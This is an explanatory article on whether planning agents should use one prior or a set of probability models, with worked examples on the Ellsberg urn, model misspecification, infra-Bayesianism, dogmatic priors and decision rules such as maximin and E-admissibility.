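# Should advanced agents plan with sets of probability models rather than one prior?

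## What is the difference between planning with one prior and planning with a set?

To plan under uncertainty, an agent needs a model of which outcomes follow which actions, and how often. Most work in decision theory gives the agent one probability distribution over the ways the world might be and has it pick the plan that does best on average. A rival tradition gives the agent a set of distributions and has it look for plans that do reasonably well under every distribution in the set.

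### Expected value, priors and policies

Take a robot that must carry a parcel across a yard. The long path always works, and a delivery by that route is worth 7. A delivery by the ramp is worth 10, but if the robot slips it earns nothing. The expected value of an option is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For an option f and a probability distribution P over possible states of the world w,

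E_P[f] = Σ_w P(w) f(w).

If the robot slips on one crossing in ten, the expected value of the ramp is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the ramp is the better choice.

Now suppose the ramp is either sound, with a slip probability of 0.1, or worn, with a slip probability of 0.5, and the robot cannot tell which. It needs a prior, the single probability distribution over possible worlds that an agent starts with. Say its prior is 0.8 for a sound ramp and 0.2 for a worn one. The overall chance of a slip is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18, so the ramp is worth 8.2.

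Bayes' rule governs what happens to the prior when evidence E comes in. The new probability of a hypothesis H is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E).

After one slip, the probability that the ramp is worn rises from 0.2 to 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.18, or about 0.56. The expected value of a second crossing falls to about 6.8, and the long path becomes the better choice.

An agent that plans works this out before any slip occurs. It chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every history (everything the agent has done and observed so far). With two parcels to deliver, taking the long path twice is worth 14 and taking the ramp twice is worth 16.4. The best policy, worth 16.44, is to start on the ramp and switch to the path after a slip. The small gain over taking the ramp twice comes entirely from planning a response to evidence the agent has not yet seen.

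Researchers usually write such problems as Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP has states, actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. The agent always sees which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives only observations that carry some information about the state. The robot faces a small POMDP in which the ramp's condition is the hidden state and the slips are the observations. An agent that knows all the probabilities can use Bayes' rule to condense a long history into one distribution over the hidden states, and plan from that.

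### Chance and ambiguity

All of these calculations depend on the figure of 0.2. Few people would object to that figure if the robot's designers had inspected thousands of similar ramps and found a fifth of them worn. But the designers may have had no good reason to choose it, and if they picked it because the software required a number, the policy is based on a guess.

An agent might face two coins. Someone has tossed the first a thousand times and seen 500 heads. Nobody has tossed the second or knows whether it is bent. An agent with one prior, and no reason to favour either side, will normally give heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins. That number is based on a thousand tosses for the first coin, and the remaining uncertainty about its next toss is ordinary chance. For the second coin, 0.5 reflects only the lack of any reason to lean one way.

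In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where probabilities are known or calculable, and uncertainty, where they are not. An agent with no grounds to assign one probability is now said to face Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity. The economist Daniel Ellsberg introduced the term "ambiguity" in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) and tied it to the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of the available information. A question can therefore remain ambiguous despite ample data if the data conflict. As an everyday example, Gilboa and Marinacci, in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2011), entered one 70-year-old smoker's medical details into five online calculators of heart-disease risk and got ten-year estimates from 25% to 53%.

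A defender of single priors can reply that a prior does represent the difference between the coins. Suppose the agent starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. A single head then moves its estimate from 0.5 to about 0.5005 for the well-tested coin, and from 0.5 to 0.67 for the untested one. Philosophers call an estimate's resistance to new evidence resiliency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) grants the point but notes that resiliency cannot justify a preference for betting on the tested coin. The two bets have the same expected value on a single toss, so an agent that maximises expected value must be indifferent between them. Many people are not indifferent, and much of the disagreement is about whether they ought to be.

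### Credal sets and lower expectations

The alternative is to represent the agent's uncertainty with a credal set, a closed convex set C of probability distributions. "Convex" means that if two distributions belong to the set, every weighted average of them does too. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so that a worst member exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion. When evidence arrives, the agent standardly applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately.

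An option now has a range of expected values, one for each distribution in the set. The lowest of them is its lower expectation:

lower expectation of f = min over P in C of E_P[f].

For the tested coin, the set can shrink to the single value 0.5 or to a narrow band around it. For the untested coin, it can be the whole interval from 0 to 1. A bet that pays 10 on heads has a lower expectation of 5 with the tested coin and 0 with the untested coin, and the same is true of a bet that pays 10 on tails.

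To find the minimum expected value, the agent has to check only the set's corners (its extreme points), because expected value is linear in the probabilities. Quaeghebeur (2024), in *Introduction to imprecise probabilities*, gives an example with three outcomes, A, B and O, whose best-estimate probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The estimate receives two-thirds of the weight, and the remaining third can be divided among the outcomes in any way. An option is worth 1 on A, 0 on B and −1 on O. Its expected value is −1/4 under the best estimate and 1/6, −1/6 and −1/2 at the three corners, so the lower expectation is −1/2. Sets of this kind suit an agent that has a preferred model but does not fully trust it.

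Suppose the robot's designers can say only that the probability of a worn ramp is between 0.1 and 0.6. One trip over the ramp then has an expected value between 6.6 and 8.6. If the robot follows the maximin rule, which selects the option with the highest lower expectation, it compares 6.6 with the certain 7 and takes the long path. With two parcels, the robot compares whole policies. Starting on the ramp and switching after a slip has a lower expectation of 13.72, against 14 for taking the path twice, so the robot takes the path both times. It therefore learns nothing about the ramp's condition, whereas a robot with a single prior of 0.2 tries the ramp and learns from what happens.

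### The Ellsberg urn

The best-known argument for sets concerns a choice with no sequence in it at all. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are black and the other 60 are red or yellow, in a proportion that nobody has disclosed. The agent draws one ball at random and wins a prize of 10 if its colour matches the bet. (Ellsberg made red the known colour and the prize $100, which changes nothing in the reasoning.)

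The agent knows that black has probability 1/3. Red has some probability x between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has the remaining 2/3 − x. The distributions for all such x form the agent's credal set, whose two corners correspond to an urn with no red balls and an urn with no yellow ones.

| Bet | Pays if black | Pays if red | Pays if yellow | Range of expected value | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
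| Black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Red | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 to 6.67 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 to 10 | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

People commonly prefer black to red when offered the first two bets, and red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow when offered the last two. In both cases, they choose the bet whose lowest expected payoff across the set of models is higher.

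No single prior yields this pair of choices. An agent that maximises expected value and prefers black to red must have P(black) > P(red). If it also prefers red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow, then P(red) + P(yellow) > P(black) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(red) > P(black), which contradicts the first inequality, whatever the size of the prize. An agent that plans with a set can make both choices because it judges each bet by its worst case, which is the urn with no red balls for red and the urn with no yellow balls for black-or-yellow.

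The choices also break a principle that many people find compelling, which the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. Within each pair, the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so it seems that the payoff for yellow should not affect which bet is better. In 1954 Savage built this principle into a set of axioms and proved that any agent whose preferences obey them acts as if it were maximising expected value under one probability distribution. Ellsberg put such choices to colleagues and explained the conflict with the axioms. After reflection, a number of the colleagues, including Savage, wished to keep their answers.

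Ellsberg said that these observations were informal. Laboratory studies have since found the pattern many times, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some newer experiments in which it was rarer than the literature had assumed. The pattern can also be explained without treating it as rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, suggest that people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet may have rigged the odds, to an experiment in which nobody has. Gilboa and Marinacci set out another reply, based on symmetry. Nothing in the description of the urn favours red over yellow, so a sensible prior would give each of them 1/3, and the agent would be indifferent within both pairs. The agent could even toss a fair coin to decide between red and yellow, which would give it a one-in-three chance of winning whatever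 the urn contains.

The symmetry reply works well for urns but less well where there is no comparable symmetry, as when a robot meets an unfamiliar ramp or a forecaster is asked about the price of copper in twenty years. Ellsberg proposed a weighted average of the expected value under the agent's best estimate and the lower expectation, with more weight on the estimate as confidence in it grows. He did not recommend judging by the worst case alone, since that would ignore whatever evidence the agent has.

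### Where sets came from, and what the dispute is about

Researchers in several fields arrived at sets of distributions by different routes. The philosopher Isaac Levi began defending them in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* quotes his view that an agent may understand its evidence clearly and still judge a precise number "unwarranted and arbitrary". The statistician Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* supplied much of the mathematics and popularised the term "imprecise probabilities", which statisticians and philosophers now use for the subject.

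Economists mostly start from *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, in which Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave axioms for planning with a set of priors, as Savage had for planning with a single prior. They weakened one of the usual axioms, so that mixing two options with a third must preserve the agent's preference between them only when the third has a constant payoff. They also added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which says that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. An agent satisfies these and the remaining standard axioms exactly when it ranks options by their lower expectation over some closed convex set of priors.

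Engineers came to the idea through robust control and robust Markov decision processes (MDPs). In robust control, a controller must work for every model of a machine within stated error bounds. In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities are known only to lie in a set. In AI alignment, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents whose hypotheses are sets of distributions.

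Supporters of sets hope to make agents safer when their models are wrong. An agent whose single prior leaves out the true world can become confident in a false model and act on it. A plan that does tolerably under every distribution in a broad set has a guaranteed minimum expected value, provided the truth lies in the set. Gilboa and Marinacci report a further argument, based on honesty: an agent with one prior must produce a probability for every question and has no way to answer "I don't know".

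Critics think the drawbacks of planning with a set outweigh the benefits. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that choices that seem reasonable in the urn example lead to absurd ones when an agent makes several decisions in sequence. The agent may let money it has already spent influence a later choice, turn down free information, or pick an option that is worse whatever happens. Anyone who can foresee when an agent will reverse its plans may also be able to exploit it. And an agent that guards against every distribution in a large set may hardly act at all, like the robot that takes the long path to avoid a ramp that is probably sound. Most of these objections concern behaviour over many steps, whereas a bet on the urn involves only one.

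## What goes wrong when a single prior leaves out the truth?

An agent with one prior can recover from giving the truth too low a probability, but not from leaving it out. If the robot's designers had put the probability of a worn ramp at 0.01 instead of 0.2, enough slips would still convince the robot that the ramp was worn. Under Bayes' rule, however, a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. A robot that considers only sound ramps and worn ramps will never conclude that the ramp is safe by day and icy at night.

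### What learning guarantees when the truth is included

In learning theory, realizability is the assumption that the true world is among the agent's models. For a prior over a countable list of hypotheses, this means the true hypothesis starts with positive probability, however small. Game theorists say such a prior contains a grain of truth.

A grain of prior probability on the true hypothesis is enough for good predictions. If that probability is w, the agent gives any run of observations at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it, because the agent's probability is a weighted average over all its hypotheses. The log of the agent's probability is therefore at most ln(1/w) below the log of the true probability, no matter how long the run. With w = 0.01, this limit is about 4.6 over the agent's whole life, so large errors must eventually become rare.

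*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Brittany Gelb, 2025), part of a series on infra-Bayesianism, cites a more general theorem by the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If the prior contains a grain of truth and the agent keeps to one policy, the agent's predictions eventually match what it observes. The guarantee does not cover what the agent never observes, so a robot that always takes the long path can forecast its deliveries perfectly and still be wrong about the ramp.

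### The nearest model can be a bad one

If the true world is not among the agent's models, the agent faces misspecification. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that the influence of poorly chosen prior weights fades as data accumulate, whereas more data generally do not make up for a missing model. What the agent learns instead depends on a measure of distance called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true distribution P and a model Q,

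D(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

A model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth is the average amount, per observation, by which the log-probability under the truth exceeds the log-probability under the model. If two models start with equal weight, the log odds between them after n observations are typically close to n times the difference between their divergences.

Suppose an agent considers two models of a coin, one in which the probability of heads is 0.2 and one in which it is 0.7, and gives each model a probability of 1/2. The coin is in fact fair. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the fair coin is about 0.223 for the first model and 0.087 for the second, a difference of 0.136 per flip. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the odds are therefore e^(100 × 0.136), or roughly 800,000 to 1, in favour of the second model. The agent now values a bet that pays 10 on heads at 7, although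 it is worth 5. If offered the bet repeatedly at 6.50, it will accept every time and lose 1.50 per flip on average. Before the first flip, it would have refused because its overall probability of heads was 0.45, so updating on the data has made its estimate less accurate and the agent far more confident.

Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior (the distribution that the agent holds after updating) ends up only on the models nearest the truth in KL divergence. If several models are equally near, the posterior need not settle. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, illustrate this with a fair coin and two models that put the chance of heads at 0.2 and 0.8. Neither model is better, so a sensible agent would stay undecided. But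 each head multiplies the odds on 0.8 by four and each tail divides them by four, so 55 heads and 45 tails produce odds of about a million to one. More than a third of 100-flip runs are at least that uneven. As the flips continue, the agent swings between near-certainty in one model and near-certainty in the other.

Later work extended Berk's result and found its limits. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a version for much richer families of models. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, gave examples showing that such theorems need assumptions beyond the usual ones. Grünwald and van Ommen found that Bayesian updating failed on an ordinary curve-fitting problem. Half of their data points lay exactly at the origin and the other half scattered around a flat line,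 while the models assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The flat line was the closest of these models to the truth, but Bayesian updating produced needlessly complicated curves. In a related experiment, the average squared error of Bayesian updating was about three times that of the best available model until the agent had seen about 100 points.

Even when the posterior does reach the nearest model, that model may be a poor guide to action. KL divergence weights each outcome by how often it occurs, regardless of how much it matters. Suppose each crossing of the ramp makes the robot slip with probability 0.1 and wrecks it, a loss of 10,000, with probability 0.001. Model A has the right chance of a slip but puts the chance of a wreck at 0.00001. Model B has the right chance of a wreck but doubles the chance of a slip. Their divergences from the truth are about 0.004 and 0.037, so a robot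 that learns from the records of many crossings will come to trust model A. Under A, a crossing is worth 8.9, compared with 7 for the long path, but its true value is about −1. The robot would have chosen the long path if it had planned with model B, even though B's divergence from the truth is about ten times larger.

When an agent acts on what it learns, its actions affect which data it sees, so the model nearest the truth can change with its behaviour. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study such agents in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* and note that the agents' actions sometimes never converge.

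### Why an advanced agent should expect misspecification

Adding the missing model is harder when an agent shares its world with other learning agents than when it is modelling a coin. In repeated matching pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player considers only two strategies for its opponent, "always heads" and "always tails". The player who wants a match will guess on the first round and then copy whatever the opponent showed. The opponent hasn't considered this strategy, because it depends on the history. Adding it to both players' lists changes the best response again, and the new best response may also be missing from the lists.

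The grain-of-truth problem is to find a reasonably broad class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed it in 1993, and several impossibility results followed. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal solution that covers all computable strategies. The solution relies on a reflective oracle, an idealised device that lets programs make consistent predictions about one another and themselves. A computer can approximate the resulting strategies ever more closely but can't, in general, calculate how close it has come. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) still regard the problem as open for a general and natural class of strategies. They add that realizability fails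 whenever the environment contains agents similar to or more powerful than the learner.

Gelb makes the same argument about the real world. An agent can't hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has, and the world, which includes the agent's own hardware, takes more than that to model. The same limit applies to an agent that plans to modify itself and needs a model of the result. Gelb quotes Kosoy's remark that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

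A commenter on Gelb's post objected that learning does not always require simulation. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, or the size of the largest group with no two joined. Both are intractable to compute in general, but a learner can tell them apart by querying one network in which every pair of points is joined, since the first answer is then the number of points and the second is 1. Someone replied that the example was true but mostly immaterial, because nobody is likely to write down a learnable class of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the real universe. That seems right for any agent that people could build, although it leaves open how much harm the inexactness does.

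Gelb's main example of harm is a betting game with two yes-or-no questions, each of which has the answer yes with probability 1/2. Omega, a powerful predictor, chooses which one to ask. Bob, who has a single prior, may answer yes, answer no or decline to bet. He wins 1.10 if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong. Bob assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth. Whatever his joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice, he gives either yes or no a probability of at least 1/2 once he hears the question. He therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, so he always bets. But Omega foresees how Bob would answer each question and asks one that he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only when he would have been right on both, which has probability 1/4, so his average result is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475.

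Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian player, has a credal set that contains every joint distribution Bob might have held. Whatever answers she plans to give, the set includes a distribution in which Omega asks the question she would get wrong, so the lower expectation of betting is negative and she declines.

Gelb calls this a Dutch book, a series of bets that look fair in advance but together guarantee a loss, although Bob loses on average and not in every round. Bob could also avoid the loss by considering models in which the question he hears depends on how he would answer it. Gelb replies that Bob would have to postulate an odd causal structure, but that structure is correct for someone who really does face Omega. The game is better evidence that a missing hypothesis can lead to losses than that Bayes' rule is flawed.

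### Priors that prevent exploration

An agent can still behave badly when its prior gives the true environment positive probability. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, gives positive probability to every computable environment and maximises expected discounted reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI may never explore if it has a bad prior of this kind.

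The construction starts with an ordinary universal prior, any computable policy and rewards scaled between 0 and 1. It adds an environment that matches the ordinary prior's predictions as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. The resulting mixture, called a dogmatic prior, gives this environment weight 1/(1+ε) and the ordinary prior weight ε/(1+ε), where ε is a small number. While the agent follows the policy, the two make identical predictions, so no evidence shifts the weights. The agent expects a reward of at most ε/(1+ε) from departing, because only the ordinary prior allows any reward afterward. With ε = 0.01, the agent will stick to a policy that it expects to yield 0.02 even if another policy would yield 1.

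The agent's forecasts along its chosen path become accurate, so it sees no sign of trouble. Leike and Hutter extend the result to Bayesian reinforcement learners in general, except in certain environments where the agent can always recover from a mistake. They regard dogmatic priors as unnatural, but there is no agreed definition of a natural prior.

Extra exploration helps, as in Thompson sampling, where the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. Wyeth and colleagues use this method to prove that agents in unknown games eventually play close to best responses to one another. But exploration can be dangerous where some mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter point out that one exploring agent with a long-run guarantee must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

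A credal set would not remove this problem. If the set contained the punishing environment, the lower expectation of any departure from the policy would be zero, and an agent using the maximin rule would stick to the policy just as firmly.

### Bayesian repairs

The most direct repair is a wider prior. If the agent with the two-model coin allows every chance of heads from 0.2 to 0.7, its estimate will settle near 0.5. This is harder in richer problems. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that the agent generally needs a family of models that includes every mixture of its members if it is to learn as fast as it would with a correct model. In their curve-fitting problem, this would mean allowing noise of unlimited complexity, which they call impractical.

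A prior that is broad in one respect can still leave out the truth in another. Gelb describes an agent that considers every possible bias of a coin but assumes that flips are independent. The coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, and so on. The agent never approximates this sequence well, because at the end of each block it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that will not appear in the next one.

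A hierarchical prior, which is a prior over priors, lets the agent learn the weights from experience across many related tasks. This can correct poor weights, but it cannot add a world that none of the lower-level priors includes. Guarantees in this area often still assume that the prior includes the true world. For example, *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) proves a bound on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with a benchmark policy, but the proof requires a correct prior.

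Tempering deals with overconfidence. The agent raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule, so that

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method sets η by checking how well individual models drawn from the tempered posterior predict each new observation. In their curve-fitting problem, it set η to about 0.4 and performed very well. They also tried choosing η by standard Bayesian means, which failed.

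In the two-model coin example, tempering with η = 0.4 reduces the odds after 100 flips from 800,000 to 1 to about 230 to 1. The agent still favours the wrong model, and after 250 flips it is as confident as it would have been after 100 without tempering. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, cite a similar general result that, with a fixed power and plenty of data, tempering changes the spread of the posterior but not its centre. There is also no settled way to choose the power. As data accumulated on the same misspecified regression problem, some of the selection methods they tested chose powers that approached a constant, while others chose powers that shrank towards zero.

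Jewson reviews a more drastic change, which replaces the likelihood with a loss function suited to the task. The agent then looks for the model that does best at the task, which would help the robot that trusted model A. However, the scale of the loss function is arbitrary, so someone has to calibrate it before the agent's stated uncertainty is meaningful.

Model checking instead tests whether the data look plausible under any model the agent has. If heads had a chance of 0.7, a run of 100 flips would contain 50 heads or fewer only about twice in 100,000 tries. An agent that ran this check would distrust its favourite model despite the enormous odds in that model's favour. But it wouldn't know what to believe instead, and it would discover the problem only after collecting the data, which may be too late if an early mistake is permanent. These checks also can't expose a dogmatic prior, whose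 predictions come true as long as the agent obeys it. Analysts can also rerun a decision under several alternative models to see whether the answer changes, which is already close to planning with a set. Jewson describes such sensitivity analysis as traditional but says that formal versions are rare.

A prior that leaves out the truth does not always need repair. The agent that puts the chance of heads at 0.7 makes the right decision whenever the price of the bet is below 5 or above 7. In standard linear regression, the model nearest to the truth in KL divergence also has the lowest squared error in the family, so an agent that finds it and cares only about squared error could not have chosen a better model from that family.

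*Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) shows that a small change in a wrong assumption can make an algorithm fail. The algorithm was not Bayesian. It chose repeatedly between two options with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, starting with 500 earlier samples of each from a related problem. When those samples led it to put an upper limit of 0.54 on the better option's average reward, it still found that option, and its regret grew only logarithmically. When they led it to set the limit at 0.45, below the true average of the worse option, it chose the worse option on almost every round, and its regret grew in proportion to time. The two limits differ by only 0.09, and an algorithm that rarely tries the better option has little chance to learn which case it is in.

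## How does an agent choose when its models disagree?

When the distributions in a credal set favour different options, the agent needs a further rule to reach a decision.

Suppose an agent knows only that the probability p of some event H lies between 0.3 and 0.7. It can take a sure payment of 4, a bet that pays 10 if H happens, or a bet that pays 10 if H doesn't. The expected value is 10p for the bet on H and 10(1 − p) for the bet against it. Each bet is therefore worth between 3 and 7, and as p changes, one gains exactly what the other loses. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues use an almost identical problem in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* to distinguish three decision rules.

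### Maximin, maximality and E-admissibility

Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the option with the highest lower expectation. The sure payment's lower expectation is 4 and each bet's is 3, so the agent takes the sure payment.

Maximality compares options two at a time. It rules out f only if the menu contains some other option g with

E_P[g] > E_P[f] for every P in the credal set C.

The bet on H is better than the sure payment when p is above 0.4 and worse when it is below, so neither rules out the other. Neither option rules out the other in the remaining two pairs either, so maximality permits all three options.

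E-admissibility permits f only if there is at least one P in C for which

E_P[f] ≥ E_P[g] for every g on the menu.

The bet on H passes this test when p is 0.5 or more, and the bet against H passes when p is 0.5 or less. The sure payment fails because one of the bets is worth at least 5 whatever p is. E-admissibility therefore rules out the sure payment, which maximin selects.

Every E-admissible option is also maximal, because no other option does better under the distribution that makes it best. A maximal option can fail to be E-admissible when different options do better than it under different distributions, as the two bets do here.

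The same pattern appears in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes 2018), which considers a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7, with six options. Maximin selects only a constant payment of 2.35, which is not the best option at any chance of heads in that range. Maximality permits that payment and three other options, and E-admissibility permits only those three. An agent with a single prior would also choose one of those three, but its choice would change at probabilities of heads of 2/5 and 2/3.

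### Letting a coin decide

Now suppose the agent can also flip a fair coin, betting on H if it lands heads and against H if it lands tails. Whether or not H happens, the agent has a one-in-two chance of winning 10, so this mixture has an expected value of 5 under every distribution, provided that nothing that influences H can react to the coin. An agent using maximin prefers the mixture to the sure 4. Maximality now rules out the sure 4 too, because the mixture has a higher expected value under every distribution.

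Schervish and colleagues prove again a theorem of Peter Walley's that covers such cases. If the credal set is closed and the agent may mix its options in any proportions, maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options. The maximin choice is then E-admissible. In the example, this choice is optimal at p = 0.5, the least favourable prior.

How much the rules differ therefore depends partly on whether agents can randomise. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that they can. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) replies that menus containing every mixture of their options are the exception, and that if every menu did, nobody could face a choice between just two options. Walley's assumption looks easier to defend for software with a random number generator than for people, although the software would also have to abide by the result.

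### Ordering and independence

Two axioms of expected utility theory matter here, ordering and independence. Ordering requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them, and that its preferences are transitive. Independence requires that mixing each of two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes which one the agent prefers.

Maximin keeps ordering, because every option has one score. Gilboa and Schmeidler combine ordering with uncertainty aversion and with certainty-independence, the weakened axiom that covers only mixtures with a constant payoff. Their other three axioms are common ones:

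- **Continuity:** if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture of them is worse.
- **Monotonicity:** an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- **Non-degeneracy:** the agent isn't indifferent between all its options.

The three-option example violates full independence. The agent prefers the sure 4 to the bet on H, which has a lower expectation of 3. If each is mixed half and half with the bet against H, the preference reverses, because the mixture with the sure 4 has a lower expectation of 3.5 and the mixture with the bet on H has one of 5. Mixing each with a constant payoff of 2 instead gives lower expectations of 3 and 2.5, so the preference stands. The bet against H reverses the preference because it pays exactly when the bet on H doesn't. Gilboa and Schmeidler object to full independence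 because it leaves out this kind of hedging.

Maximality and E-admissibility satisfy independence but not ordering. Under any one distribution, the expected value of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected values of its parts. So if f has a higher expected value than g under every distribution, mixing both with the same third option cannot change that. Mixing two options that E-admissibility forbids also cannot produce one that it permits.

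Without ordering, the agent may neither prefer one of two options nor be indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this indecision from indifference by checking whether a small improvement to one option creates a preference for it. If the agent were indifferent between the sure 4 and the bet on H, it would prefer a sure 4.10 to the bet. But both rules still permit it to choose either the 4.10 or the bet.

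E-admissibility departs further from ordering than maximality does. It permits the sure 4 when the only alternative is either the bet on H or the bet against H, but forbids it when both bets are available. No ranking of the three options could produce those verdicts.

### The case for E-admissibility

Levi accepts this result because of what he thinks a credal set represents. He distinguishes an agent that has one prior but cannot say exactly what it is from an agent that, after full reflection, refuses to settle on one. The first agent can work out that it shouldn't take the sure 4 from the menu of three, since one of the bets is better whatever its prior is. The second agent can still use every distribution it has not ruled out to evaluate options. In Levi's view, an agent should not choose an option that is best under none of the distributions it still allows, just as it should not accept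 a proposition it has ruled out as impossible.

He objects that maximality ignores how good the alternatives are. If the sure payment rises from 4 to 6, it becomes the best option whenever p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so E-admissibility now permits it. Maximality permits all three options in both cases, even though a payment of 4 is never the best option.

Levi objects that an agent using maximin takes the sure 4 from the menu of three, yet prefers a coin toss between the other two options to the sure 4. He would let the agent use lower expectations only to choose among options that are already E-admissible. This rule is also odd, because withdrawing an option the agent was not going to take can change its choice. In the example, the two bets have equal lower expectations, so the agent may bet on H. If someone then withdraws the bet against H, both remaining options are E-admissible, and the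 agent switches to the sure 4 because its lower expectation is higher.

Levi also cites Teddy Seidenfeld's 1988 objection, which concerns decisions made in sequence, to any rule that keeps ordering but violates independence. Before the coin toss, an agent using maximin values the mixture at 5. After the toss, it holds one of the two bets, and it values either one the same as a sure 3. If someone replaced both bets with a sure 3, the agent would regard each replacement as fair, but the value of the whole arrangement would fall from 5 to 3. An agent that is undecided between a bet and a range of sure payments never regards such a replacement as fair, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

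A defender of maximin can reply to these arguments that knowing one of the bets is better doesn't help an agent that can't tell which. If the agent has no way to randomise, any bet it makes may be worth only 3, and choosing the sure 4 protects it from that. If it can randomise, maximin no longer recommends the sure 4, and this disagreement with Levi disappears. The sequential objection remains, because it arises from how maximin values the mixture itself.

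### Does maximin recommend itself?

Uncertainty about which decision it will face can create such a mixture for an agent, much like a coin toss. Suppose the agent will be offered either a choice between the sure 4 and the bet on H or a choice between the sure 4 and the bet against H, with equal probability. Which choice it is offered has no bearing on whether H happens. An agent using maximin will take the sure 4 in either case. But if it must instruct a deputy before it knows the offer, it will tell the deputy to take whichever bet comes up, because that policy is worth 5 under every distribution, while always taking the sure payment is worth 4.

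Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a decision theory self-undermining if it rejects its own recommendations in this way. In their example, based on Ellsberg's urn, they add 1 to every payoff of the two bets that people usually refuse and give the agent an even chance of facing either pair of bets. An agent that follows maximin in both pairs expects 5 whatever the colour of the ball, while one that makes the opposite choices expects 6. They also show that any violation of independence produces this kind of conflict for some probabilities of facing different decisions. Expected utility theory is never self-undermining in this sense, as long as the agent's choice doesn't influence the state of the world.

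One might reply that maximin is meant for ordinary choices, not choices between strategies. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that its proponents present it as a general theory, and that every choice between strategies has an ordinary counterpart with the same payoffs and probabilities. A better reply may be that the argument assumes the agent has exact probabilities for which decisions it will face, but not for H. In the example with the deputy, the conflict arises when the chance of the first offer is known and lies between 0.25 and 0.75. If the agent had no idea which offer would come, the lowest expected payoff of the instruction to bet would be 3, because the bet on H might be offered when p was 0.3. Maximin would then recommend the sure 4 for the choice between strategies, as it does for the ordinary choice. But an agent that had seen many offers would often have good evidence about their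 frequency.

E-admissibility and maximality do better on this test. An agent can pick one distribution from its set, maximise expected value under it in every decision, and satisfy both rules at both levels. But it often can't choose freely among the permitted options each time. An example from *Lecture 4* (Pettigrew 2025) works well with the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. Someone will offer the agent a bet that pays 10 on H, at a price equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. When the price is between 3 and 7, both rules permit the agent to accept or decline. If it tosses a coin in those cases, its expected value is 0.20 lower, under every distribution in the set, than if it had acted as though the probability of H were 0.5.

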